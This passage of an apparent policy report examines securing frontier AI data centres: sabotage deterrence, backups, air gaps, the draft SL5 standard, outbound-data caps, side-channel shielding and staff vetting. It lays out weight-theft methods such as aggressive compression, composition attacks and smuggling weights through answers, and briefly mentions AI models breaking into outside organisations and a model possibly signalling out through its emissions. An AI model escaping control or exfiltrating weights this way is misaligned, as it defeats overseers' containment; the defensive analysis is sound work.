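The proposed sabotage starts with spying and covert tampering with a training run. It can escalate to cyberattacks on power and cooling, and then to physical strikes on data centres. To keep the arrangement stable, the proposal recommends that states make these steps clear in advance, build data centres away from cities, and be open enough about their projects that rivals don't mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance.

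The strikes of 2026 support the claim that this kind of sabotage is feasible, but they are much weaker evidence that the threat of it deters anyone. In late September, Russian attacks damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres, although Ukraine had long-range drones and could retaliate. Ukraine did so two weeks later, and President Zelensky said, "We always respond in kind." A supporter of the theory could fairly reply that countries already at war have little left to deter, but then the strikes can't count in the theory's favour either. Neither Iran nor Ukraine was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence.

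Iran's threat against Stargate UAE is a closer test, because it named an AI project before any attack on it. The Emirates did not abandon the project, but officials now plan to spread most of it over several locations and are considering putting parts underground, according to Reuters' sources. Such protection is a problem for the theory, which works only while data centres stay vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missile defence and agreed to limit it in a 1972 treaty. A comparable treaty for AI would require states to leave their most expensive data centres exposed to attack.

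A second difficulty is that a satellite can measure a site's fans but can't show what its chips are computing. A rival might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one, particularly as better methods reduce the computing a project needs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect spies to supply the missing information, and RAND's estimates suggest that a top state would often succeed against ordinary security. But SL5 is meant to stop those spies, and rivals may fear a model more when better protection leaves them knowing less about it. Inspections could reassure them without giving them the weights, but only if inspectors could verify what the chips were doing without learning how to copy it.

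A state also might not carry out the threat. Iran and Ukraine attacked countries or companies that they already associated with an enemy in a war. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas, or an American one on a site in Inner Mongolia, would risk nuclear war for only a delay, since copies of the model would probably survive elsewhere. Supporters can answer that covert sabotage carries less risk, and that a delay of a few months may be enough if the race is close. The first answer is stronger, but it implies that a physical strike would be a last resort and that the cyberattacks and insiders described in the previous section are the more likely threat in peacetime.

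Nuclear deterrence is most stable when each side's weapons would survive a surprise attack, because then neither side gains by attacking first. With AI projects, however, a state that disables its rival's sites first may gain an advantage, and it has the most reason to attack just before the rival finishes moving them underground.

### Would multinational ownership make a site safer?

An attacker that hits a site owned by twenty countries would anger all of their governments, and may kill its own citizens if some of them work there. A rival that is a member of the institution would also destroy its own investment. It would have less reason to fear the project, because it would know what the project was doing and share in the results.

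However, Iran threatened the Abu Dhabi project even though American companies and Japan's SoftBank are partners in it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military, Haranas reported. Foreign involvement therefore gave Iran a reason to attack. A multinational site could become a target in a war involving any one of its members.

Which effect is larger depends on which countries are excluded. Excluded powers would have the same reasons to attack a laboratory owned by one military alliance as they would a national laboratory, and more governments to resent. The members' defence pacts would help deter an attack, but such pacts usually cover the host country's territory regardless of who owns the building. A laboratory that included both the United States and China would be a much less attractive target, but its weights would be much harder to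 keep secret because the two states most capable of stealing them would both have staff inside.

A data centre's host country may affect its risk of physical attack more than its owners do. A site in a country without foreign bases or hostile neighbours is less likely to be attacked than one beside an air base, whoever owns it.

### Protecting the weights

A strike can destroy the only copy of a model's weights, or it can make the weights easier to steal.

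Off-site copies are a cheap protection against data loss. Yandex customers who used its backup tools lost nothing, and the company has since switched backups on by default, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). In the Gulf, most customers had moved elsewhere by September, using backups or data they could still reach. The 100,000 terabytes that Yandex may have lost would hold 50,000 copies of a two-terabyte model, so a laboratory can easily afford to store one copy elsewhere. During training, it should also send out checkpoints, which are larger because they include the extra numbers needed to resume the run. If it sends one every six hours, it loses at most six hours of training progress in a strike. The copies should be in a different region, since a second building in Bahrain did not save data kept only in Bahrain.

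However, each copy gives a thief another target, and RAND rated searching for a less protected copy as one of the easier ways for a state to steal a model. An off-site copy therefore needs as much protection as the original. The laboratory can reduce the risk by encrypting the copy and keeping the key at a third location, so that a thief needs to obtain both the copy and the key.

Theft becomes easier during an emergency because normal controls fail. Firefighters have to enter quickly, cameras may have no power, and contractors new to the site arrive to clear damaged equipment. Yandex moved three supercomputers within weeks and arranged for three competitors to take over customers' services. A laboratory with a dangerous model would have to keep control of the weights during a similar move and handover. An encrypted drive is useless to someone who takes it from the rubble, provided the key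 wasn't stored with it. The laboratory also needs to decide in advance who may enter after a strike, who will escort them, and at what point staff can no longer guard the weights and should erase the on-site copy. Erasing it is safe only if a good copy exists elsewhere.

### Protecting the ability to compute

Chips and transformers can't be copied, so the remedies here are slower and far more expensive.

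The Emirates are adding interceptors and electronic jamming to the Abu Dhabi design, and Russia's digital ministry is discussing protection for Yandex's sites with the Defence Ministry. Air defence can stop most drones, but an attacker needs only a few to get through. By the same arithmetic Nevo uses for trusted staff, a defence that stops 95% of drones has only about an 8% chance of stopping all of 50. Raising that chance to 90% would require stopping 99.8% of them. These figures are illustrative, and a drone that gets through may still miss the equipment that matters. Still, a site that would need years to replace a transformer can't let many drones through.

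A public laboratory would also have to rely on the host country's armed forces, because no research institution runs its own missile batteries. This reliance would give the host more power over the site, and the weapons around the site would make it look more like a military target.

Burying the chips protects the most expensive equipment. Operators in the United States, China and Europe have already put data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves, and Emirati officials are considering mountains for the most sensitive data. Heat limits how much this can help a giant AI site. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and removing a gigawatt of it takes about 24 tonnes of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. The site still needs connections to the surface to release that heat and bring in power, and an attacker can idle the chips by cutting them. Concrete walls around the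 outdoor equipment are less ambitious and probably better value. The Insider reported that some Russian operators are already strengthening the defences around their outdoor equipment.

Spare equipment receives less attention, but it addresses the longest delays in repairs. A laboratory can buy extra transformers, pumps and switches in advance and store them far enough away to survive an attack. These parts cost much less than the chips they serve. A full set of spare chips would cost nearly as much as the original set and would soon be out of date, so it makes sense only if the laboratory uses them in the meantime, which would mean running a second site.

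Legal protection is the cheapest remedy but the least reliable. Under the laws of war, a civilian building becomes a lawful target when its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. This rule is hard to apply to data centres because one building can serve both a hospital and an army. Iran justified its strikes on Amazon's data centres by saying that they supported military activity, and Russia said that Ukrainian data centres served Ukraine's armed forces. A public laboratory could ban military work in its charter and let outsiders verify compliance, which would make such a justification harder to believe. The ban would also have to bind the laboratory's member governments, which are the users most likely to want an exception.

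On 10 October, between the second and third strikes, Yandex changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone attacks. The change may protect Yandex from its customers' claims, but it leaves them to bear the loss. A government that owns a laboratory cannot pass the loss on, so it would have to budget for rebuilding the laboratory or accept that one attack could end its work.

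## Isolating the network and the chips

Attackers can use many network routes to reach a model's weights. A site that expects attacks from one of the most capable states therefore has to control every connection, from its link to the outside world to the wires between chips. The draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 describes how a site could do this.

### The draft standard

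The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, wrote the draft. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators worked on the technical side, and a panel of executives advised them. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though being listed does not imply endorsement. Companies that would have to follow the standard therefore helped to shape it, which makes it more practical but also gives them a chance to weaken it.

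The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. A company that wants the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 can tighten its password rules shortly beforehand, but it can't put up a shielded building or train a vetting team in a few months. Chips have the longest lead time, because their makers fix the security features before manufacturing starts. A site that followed the whole draft would still fall short of SL5, which also needs most of the measures in existing high-security standards. The draft is a set of additions to SP 800-53, a widely used catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

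### From the outer network to the chip

The outermost layer is an air gap, meaning that the protected network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Developers train and use the model entirely inside that network. Offices and other sites can join it over encrypted links if they meet the same building rules. Nothing on the network is open to the public, so a company could not sell access to a model kept there. Thiergart and colleagues accept this restriction because they expect companies to earn more by using their most advanced models for internal research than by serving customers. A public laboratory would find the restriction harder to accept, because a researcher at a distant university could not query the model.

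New data still has to enter the air-gapped network, so it first goes to a physically separate staging area. Software there screens it for poisoned documents and other content designed to manipulate a model, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening does not work against sophisticated attackers. The air gap is therefore much better at stopping theft than at stopping sabotage through training data.

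The gap also has to be physical, because a wrong setting can't open a connection if there is no cable or radio to carry it. The Anthropic models that broke into outside organisations in 2026 reached the internet because of a wrong setting in another company's test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The weight enclave is a smaller isolated network inside the protected one. Its machines run only software that the operators have approved. Programmers usually type commands into a live session, but the enclave does not allow this. They write and test the code outside, then have it signed before it goes in. The signature is a number computed from the program with a secret key, and it no longer matches the program if anyone changes a single character. Two people must approve any operation on the weights.

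Signed code can still leak the weights if an attacker controls the order in which it runs. Suppose one approved program copies a block of memory and another sends results out of the enclave. Each is harmless alone, but together they can send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two defences. The chip can check that tasks run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, engineers can merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them leaks data. They can do this without the chipmaker's help, but it makes the software harder to write.

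The innermost layer is the accelerator, which has to protect the weights even from the server it is plugged into. The maker builds a secret identity key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware (its built-in software) carries the maker's signature, then produces a signed report of its own state, called an attestation. The owner of the weights checks the attestation before sending anything. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip blocks the server from part of its own memory, decrypts the weights there, and encrypts any results before restoring the server's access. A large model is spread over many chips, and an intruder could tap the links between them, so accelerators must also encrypt everything they send to each other.

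A chip can't multiply encrypted numbers at a useful speed, so the weights have to be unencrypted somewhere inside it. The draft therefore requires tamper protection for the processing cores and memory as well as for the part that stores the keys. For example, a chip might erase its secrets when it detects tampering. These protections don't help if someone altered the chip at the factory, so buyers also have to inspect samples, such as by X-raying them.

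### The cap on outgoing data

The draft also limits how fast data can leave the weight enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it works even if an attacker has taken over every computer inside undetected.

The shortest time in which a thief can send out a model is

t = S/(cB)

where S is the model's size, c is the factor by which the thief compresses it, and B is the permitted rate. A 10-terabyte model contains 10 trillion bytes. At 1 megabyte per second it takes 10 million seconds to leave, or about 116 days. If the thief compresses it fourfold, it takes about 29 days. These are example figures, as Thiergart and colleagues leave the actual rate to each organisation.

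Fourfold compression is already possible for models in ordinary use, which have to stay fast. A thief can compress much further by accepting a damaged copy and repairing it later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested this on small open models in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). They divided the weights into groups and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a shared table. They then compressed the remaining error in the same way and repaired the damage with further training.

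Brown and colleagues used this method to reduce a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After repair, which used about 0.01% as much text as the original training, the model scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. A 7-billion-parameter model did worse, falling from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight and to 48.5% at 1.52 bits, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink 160-fold, but they measured only the error in its weights and did not test whether the model still worked. Their results make 16-fold compression a realistic threat, but 100-fold compression of a frontier model is still a guess.

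A slower theft gives the defender more time to notice it. If the chance of detection each day is p, a theft that takes t days goes undetected with probability (1 − p)^t. The table applies this formula to the 10-terabyte model, assuming a 1% chance of detection each day.

| Compression | Time to leave at 1 megabyte per second | Chance that nobody notices in time | Cap needed to keep the time at 116 days |
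|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 days | 31% | 1 megabyte per second |
| 4-fold | 29 days | 75% | 250 kilobytes per second |
| 16-fold | 7 days | 93% | 63 kilobytes per second |
| 100-fold | 28 hours | 99% | 10 kilobytes per second |

Brown and colleagues assume a much lower chance of detection, 0.1% a day. At that rate the thief would succeed 89% of the time even without compression. A cap of 1 megabyte per second is therefore too loose against an SL5 attacker, who can work for years. In one year it would let out more than three uncompressed copies. However, these figures are for a thief who uses the whole allowance. If operators account for most of the outgoing traffic and the thief can use only a tenth of the allowance, all the times in the table's second column become ten times longer.

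A tighter cap is practical if the model mainly produces text. At about six bytes per word, 10 kilobytes per second still carries more than 1,600 words per second, enough for about 400 people reading at normal speed. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or sending out only summaries of results. A powerful model could also send a short research plan to weaker models outside the enclave, which would carry it out.

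The cap depends on the weights being much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. A public service can quickly lose this advantage, as Brown and colleagues' figures show. In their example, a thief who has broken into the servers hides pieces of a 3.6-terabyte model in a tenth of each answer sent to 200,000 fake accounts. The times below follow from their assumptions.

| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed model | Model compressed 32-fold |
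|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |

Small models are also hard to protect by capping network traffic. At 1 megabyte per second, someone could copy out a 100-gigabyte model in 28 hours without compressing it. Checkpoints cause a different problem because the site has legitimate reasons to move them. The draft requires them to leave on encrypted drives. This rule would also apply to off-site backups and would make training across several sites much harder. A traffic cap also wouldn't stop someone from carrying out a drive in their pocket or leaking a training method that fits in a few lines of text.

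Data can also leave without using the network, for example through radio signals or changes in power use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that a guarded site could limit such leaks to a few kilobits per second for less than 1% of the cost of its computers. This is a rough estimate from three weeks of research. At 5 kilobits per second, leaking a 10-terabyte model would take about 500 years, or five years if the model were compressed 100-fold. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take a twentieth of a second. A site with encrypted backups therefore needs stronger protection for its keys than this limit provides.

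Brown and colleagues also tested ways of changing the weights themselves to make theft harder. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Scrambling the weights regularly, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together, failed because an attacker could largely undo the scrambling. The most promising method was a watermark, a hidden 128-bit mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. It has almost no overhead and survived further training, though the researchers did not test it against a thief trying to remove it. A watermark could help an owner recognise a stolen model and work out which site lost it, but it can't prevent the theft.

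### Why a finished model is easier to isolate

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for sites that only run finished models (inference). RAND intends these sites to meet SL5 and believes operators could build them today with proven technology. This view is compatible with RAND's more pessimistic judgement of 2024 because it applies to a much narrower kind of site.

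RAND's design divides the site into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. A common kind is an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If questions reach the model through a diode, a thief can't send the weights back along the same line. Answers must leave on a separate line, so that line has to be the most closely controlled part of the site.

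RAND would also use formal methods for the most critical components, including the rules for passing data between the separated parts. Engineers write an exact description of what a component may do, then prove mathematically that it can do nothing else. The proof covers every case in the description, including those that testers might not think to try. But the component can still be insecure if the description contains a mistake or leaves out an attack on the hardware. Proofs are much easier for small, simple components, which is one reason RAND wants the site to have as few features as possible.

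*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 presentation by a RAND researcher and a co-author, explains some of the reasoning behind this approach. Comer and Young (2026) started from the losses a site must avoid and removed every step and feature it could do without. The resulting site has fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, few physical deliveries and hardly any staff on the premises, and it tolerates delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding protections to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside", which is a warning to any government that hopes to adapt an existing supercomputing centre.

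A training site can't make most of these choices. Its software changes constantly as researchers try new methods, so there is no final version to verify. It takes in huge amounts of outside data, while a site that runs a finished model needs to take in only questions. Its weights keep changing, which makes fingerprints less useful. People also have to enter more often. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, note that hardware in a large AI site fails daily and sometimes hourly. A site that runs one model on a few racks has far fewer failures and can leave a broken server switched off until the next scheduled visit.

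RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that the fixed software and limited connections make it unsuitable for general use. A public laboratory could use such a site for research that only requires querying a dangerous model, but not for training the model or testing new ways to study its internal computations.

### What current chips cannot do

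The nearest commercial equivalent to the draft's self-protecting accelerator is confidential computing, which creates a protected area in a computer's hardware that the computer owner's system software can't read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The processor encrypts the memory it uses, and the links from processor to GPU and from GPU to GPU carry only encrypted data. The GPU releases its session keys only after the data's owner has checked attestations from both the processor and the GPU.

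Confidential computing slows a running model only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. According to the survey, chipmakers kept the slowdown this small by giving up protection against physical attack. A cloud customer who uses confidential computing therefore still has to trust the cloud company to guard the machines.

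Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory, which holds the weights while the model runs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell encrypts both this memory and the links between GPUs, while the older H100 protects neither. However, no cloud company offered Blackwell chips in this mode at the time. *CloakLM* (2026) agrees about the links but reports that Blackwell leaves the weights in memory unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would slow the chip too much. The chip only controls which programs may read them. *CloakLM* is more recent and gives a technical reason, so a buyer should assume that someone with the right equipment and access to the hardware could read the weights.

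This weakness matters most when a model runs in someone else's building, as Anthropic's models do at Colossus 2. It would also matter in a public laboratory that let member states send their own technicians to maintain the machines.

Thiergart and colleagues list two other gaps. Blackwell relies on the server's main processor to isolate its memory and check its code, so an attacker who defeats the processor's protection may also get past the GPU's. Current products also have no defence against composition attacks. Guo and Tomlinson add the risk of sabotage. Researchers have shown that repeatedly reading parts of a GPU's memory can flip nearby bits, which can make a model much less accurate.

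No buyer can fix these problems after delivery. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to agree on security features with chipmakers while chips are still being designed. Nvidia has a reason to listen to a company that buys hundreds of thousands of chips a year. A public laboratory that makes one large purchase would have much less influence and might do better to copy a bigger customer's requirements.

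### Where ordinary standards miss AI training

In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, examined whether widely used security standards, including SP 800-53 and the international ISO 27001, suit sites that train frontier models. It concluded that the standards work well in the settings they were written for but rest on assumptions that don't hold in AI training.

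Training sites differ most from ordinary sites in their network traffic. Ordinary security standards focus on data entering or leaving a site, and rely on devices that inspect traffic between parts of the network. At a training site, most traffic flows between accelerators, too fast for ordinary inspection equipment to handle, and the links between accelerators often have no point where anyone could inspect the data. An intruder who reaches the accelerators may therefore be very hard to detect.

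The systems for managing servers remotely are another weak point. Each server contains a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart or repair the server without being on site. It works even when the main system has crashed, and it can change the firmware that starts the server. Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI sites, because malicious firmware can survive after engineers wipe the disks and reinstall the software. An attacker who can reach thousands of controllers over a shared management network can spread a single break-in through the whole site. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends giving this network the strictest protection on the site.

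The foundation also found that existing standards give too little guidance on protecting checkpoints, which an ordinary administrator might treat as backups and keep in several places. The standards have no agreed terms for events such as a poisoned checkpoint or a sabotaged training run, so a site may have no plan for them.

Responding to an attack is expensive too. Disconnecting a suspicious machine, which is the usual advice, can stop an entire training run. If a site costs $35 billion and its equipment lasts four years, each idle hour wastes about $1 million. Managers will be tempted to keep the run going until they are certain there is an attack, which gives a thief more time. A laboratory would have to decide in advance who can stop a run, and protect that person from blame for false alarms.

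The foundation proposes starting with SP 800-53 and adding requirements for AI. Thiergart and colleagues built their draft this way a month later. The foundation's study considered only sites with a single owner and a single user. A public laboratory would have many groups of users, and Guo and Tomlinson describe the conflict this creates. Users want to keep their work private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators need to know that neither is running malicious code.

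Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that AI data centres still had no established standards or best practices specifically for them. Their draft is a first step towards US government guidelines. It suggests rate limits on traffic into and out of high-security sites, but it doesn't cover buildings, staff, or power and cooling systems, which NIST is dealing with separately.

### Where developers and operators stand

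Little public information exists about how secure the leading companies are, partly because details would help attackers. The most specific estimate is one person's, from a year and a half ago. Thiergart (2025) guessed in *Security*, a talk given that May, that most frontier developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some companies were well behind.

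Anthropic has published more than most about its own measures. Its *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights. The company had also introduced "preliminary" limits on outgoing data, an idea researchers had discussed earlier in the forum post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become so tight that a thief would struggle to remove the weights before being caught, which implies they weren't that tight yet.

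These controls are mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. In the same month, Anthropic changed its safety policy so that this level of protection no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic's standard does not fully meet SL3 and falls far short of SL5.

Later incidents have mostly involved access to models rather than theft of weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.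 But the company learned of the access from an outside tip, which is a concern for a defence that depends on noticing a theft within days.

The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's policy also has no formal danger threshold for cyberattack. Yet advances in hacking ability were the main reason for changes throughout the company's latest risk report, including its appendix on protecting weights. A site that links its security to formal thresholds could therefore give a very capable hacking model too little protection.

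Outside assessments of the industry are pessimistic. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, states that current best practice falls short of SL5, and that on present trends AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches that level. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that new AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It adds that private companies tend to spend too little on security because they don't bear the full cost of a breach. Both think tanks want governments to act, but their view is consistent with what Anthropic says about its own defences. Operators' security is even harder to judge, because without a standard for AI sites, customers have no agreed way to check operators' claims.

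### The cost in research speed

Isolation slows people down much more than it slows the chips. Confidential computing may slow a chip by a few per cent, but a researcher who has to wait two days for approval of each change to a program can lose most of a week to one mistake.

Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that dividing information as strictly as US intelligence agencies do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Government security clearances are also too slow for them, and many of their engineers would refuse to move to a remote site. A company that accepted all of these drawbacks while its rivals did not could lose its lead, which helps explain why the task force aims only to give companies the option of SL5.

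The 2026 draft reduces the burden on researchers by keeping most work outside the weight enclave. They can quickly test new code elsewhere on the protected network, using weaker models or sending questions to the powerful one. Only work that needs direct access to the weights has to follow the enclave's strict rules.

Research on a model's internal computations would suffer most. Suppose a model has 100 layers and represents each token with 10,000 two-byte numbers in every layer. The record for one token is then 2 megabytes, which takes two seconds to leave the enclave at 1 megabyte per second. A page of text, about 650 tokens, takes more than 20 minutes. Researchers would have to analyse the data inside the enclave, using programs written and approved before they saw it. This would be a serious handicap, because they often decide what to look for only after exploring the data.

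Visitors would lose proportionally more than permanent staff. A three-month visit has about 65 working days, so someone who waits two days for each approval can run about 30 versions of an experiment in the enclave. A programmer with direct access might run that many in a week.

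## Securing the building and vetting the staff

The draft SL5 standard also sets rules for the building and its staff, because a thief can bypass the network by stealing a drive or picking up a chip's radio emissions from the car park. Thiergart and colleagues took the building rules from US intelligence agencies, which have spent decades guarding rooms that hold secret material. They had to invent many of the staff rules because a company can't investigate its employees the way a government can.

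### What a visitor would meet

A visitor might pass a perimeter fence, a check at the building's entrance, and then a controlled area inside. These layers give guards several chances to notice an intruder. The protected core, called a Red Zone, contains all the machines on the protected network and every desk from which someone can use them. Other parts of the building can be Black Zones, which have no network path to the core.

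People enter a Red Zone through a mantrap, a small space between two doors that can't both be open at once. Sensors check that only one person is inside, and that person must prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a pass and a code. This makes it hard to get in by following an employee or using a borrowed pass.

The Red Zone has no windows unless a safety code requires one. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also muffles speech. Phones and smartwatches stay outside because the draft allows no wireless devices. Cables carrying traffic from the weight enclave out of the Red Zone run through hardened pipes or have alarms attached.

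If a sensor detects an intruder, guards must respond within 15 minutes if the secret material is locked in an approved container, or within 5 minutes if it is not. These limits were written for documents. A running server can't be locked in such a container, so a training site would presumably need the five-minute response around the clock.

The draft also requires protection against TEMPEST leaks. Working electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves and causes fluctuations in its power supply, and a spy with a good receiver can sometimes reconstruct data from these signals. Metal shielding around the Red Zone blocks the radio waves, and equipment on the power lines hides the fluctuations. Racks in the weight enclave also need their own shielded cabinets, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues also want the cabinets because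 an advanced model might vary its own emissions to send messages out. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, ordinary data centre standards rarely include sufficient protection against such leaks.

### Rules written for rooms

Most of these building rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The directive's formal text, ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, applies them to every SCIF, a room where US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive secrets. A SCIF can be as small as a shipping container or as large as a building, and it typically costs $350 to $1,000 per square foot, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*.

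In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), radio shielding adds 100% of the cost of an ordinary office, while a SCIF that needs only soundproofing adds 30%. For a large, shielded building facing the highest threat, the guidance's cost factors add up to about 3.7 times the cost of an ordinary office. More than a third of that total is for security during construction, such as watching the builders, because a spy can plant a device in a wall before anyone moves in.

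Even so, the building shell is cheap compared with the chips. At $1,000 per square foot, a million square feet would cost $1 billion, a small part of the price of a giant site. But these prices are for offices, and a training site is much harder to seal.

Cooling is the hardest part of shielding a site. Air has to pass through the shielding, so builders fit vents made of many narrow metal tubes, which block radio waves much longer than the tubes are wide. The shortest waves that the cabinets must block are 3 centimetres long, so the tubes have to be about a centimetre wide. An office needs only a few such vents, but a one-gigawatt site cooled with outside air needs more than 80,000 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 10°C, and all of it would have to pass through these tubes on the way in and again on the way out. Water carries the same heat through far smaller openings, so a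 water-cooled site is easier to shield.

The number of cabinets is another difficulty. At 72 chips to a rack, Stargate Abilene's B300 chips alone would fill 4,200 racks. If all of those racks were used to train a dangerous model, each would need a shielded cabinet that still let in power, coolant and fast data links, and that technicians could open for repairs and close without leaving a gap.

Thiergart and colleagues say they have not settled how much shielding the racks need, or whether to isolate a weight enclave by rack, by room or by building. They suggest that a site guarding only against the theft of weights and keys could apply fewer of the rules than one also guarding against sabotage. The task force presented AI705, a version of the directive for AI data centres, at a July 2026 workshop whose agenda NIST (2026) published. Its members are also building mock SL5 data centres with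 AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme.

The directive is also changing. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) described an update that makes radio shielding compulsory and would force many existing SCIFs to rebuild. However, Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* reports that in May 2026 the government dropped its demand for compliance plans, that version 1.5.1 still applies, and that a revision is coming. This second account is more recent, so a site designed now should probably include the shielding but not assume the details are final. Planning, building and approval usually take 12 to 24 months or longer.

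A government official approves a SCIF, but under the draft a company's own security chief would approve its Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides any meaningful assurance. Self-approval would be especially awkward for a public laboratory, because its members would have to trust a building that only the laboratory's management had certified. The members could send a joint inspection team instead, but every inspector would then learn the building's weaknesses.

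### Five levels of staff

The draft gives every job a sensitivity level (SenL) from 1 to 5, depending on how much access it provides to protected models and critical security systems.

| Level | Background checks | Main duties | Entry to a Red Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed questionnaire; repeated every 18 months at SenL-1 | Keep secrets and accept monitoring | With an escort |
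| SenL-3 | Questionnaire | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | With an escort |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also report travel plans | With an escort |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews; all checks repeated every 13 months | Also follow special rules for handling weights and accept restrictions after leaving | Without an escort, but never alone |

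Monitoring increases with access. At the lowest levels it means occasional criminal-record checks and account audits, while at SenL-5 the company closely watches everything a person does on the most sensitive systems. A team from the security, personnel and legal departments reviews warning signs and can suspend someone's access.

Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Dual authorisation requires two people, at least one of them at SenL-5, to approve operations on the weights. The US National Security Agency introduced a similar rule for sensitive data after Edward Snowden, a contractor with a security clearance, leaked its secrets in 2013, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

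Software can enforce dual authorisation by splitting a key between two people. Suppose the key is 7301. The system picks a random number, say 2950, and gives it to one person, then gives the other person the difference, 4351. Adding the two recovers the key, but either number alone is useless because the other could be anything. Real keys are far longer but are split the same way.

Nevo's example shows how much the two-person rule helps. If a developer is 98% sure of the loyalty of each of 50 people, there is a 64% chance that at least one is disloyal, but only a 26% chance that at least two are. With 10 people, the figures are 18% and 1.6%, so the rule is most effective in a small group. These figures assume that each person turns disloyal independently of the others, but an intelligence service that has recruited one employee will look for a second. Rotating the pairs makes this harder,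 because the two recruits will rarely be on duty together.

### A maintenance visit

Suppose a network switch fails inside the weight enclave, and the manufacturer sends a technician to replace it. The site has already inspected the new switch for signs of tampering. The technician leaves their phone, watch and laptop outside and goes through the mantrap. Two employees have to stay with the technician, one as escort and the other because of the two-person rule, and they log everything the technician does. Both employees must be at SenL-5, so an employee at SenL-4 could not fill either role.

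The technician opens the shielded cabinet, swaps the switch and closes the door. Someone then needs to check that the door has sealed, since a small gap can let signals out. The old switch should stay on site, because its memory may contain passwords or network settings. Before the weights return to the affected servers, the accelerators must pass a check that they are running approved firmware, and two people must authorise the transfer. A dishonest technician would have to fool both escorts and get a tampered part past inspection.

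These precautions take up a lot of staff time. If hardware failed every hour, as Guo and Tomlinson found it sometimes does, and each repair took two hours, escorting the technicians would occupy about 17 full-time employees. All of them would need the same clearance as the people who handle the weights. If the laboratory were 98% sure that each one was loyal, the chance that all 17 were loyal would be only 71%. A separate clearance for escorts would be safer, because they need to enter the room but never to approve an operation on the weights. The site could also wait until several machines had failed and repair them in one visit, but this would leave expensive chips idle. RAND's design for sites that only run finished models avoids most of this work by restricting physical access.

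### What an employer cannot find out

The questionnaire in the draft imitates the US government's security clearance form, but a company can check the answers only against sources a private employer can legally use. It can't search intelligence files or ask an allied spy agency about an applicant's contacts. A foreign intelligence service that prepares a recruit carefully will make sure the public record looks clean.

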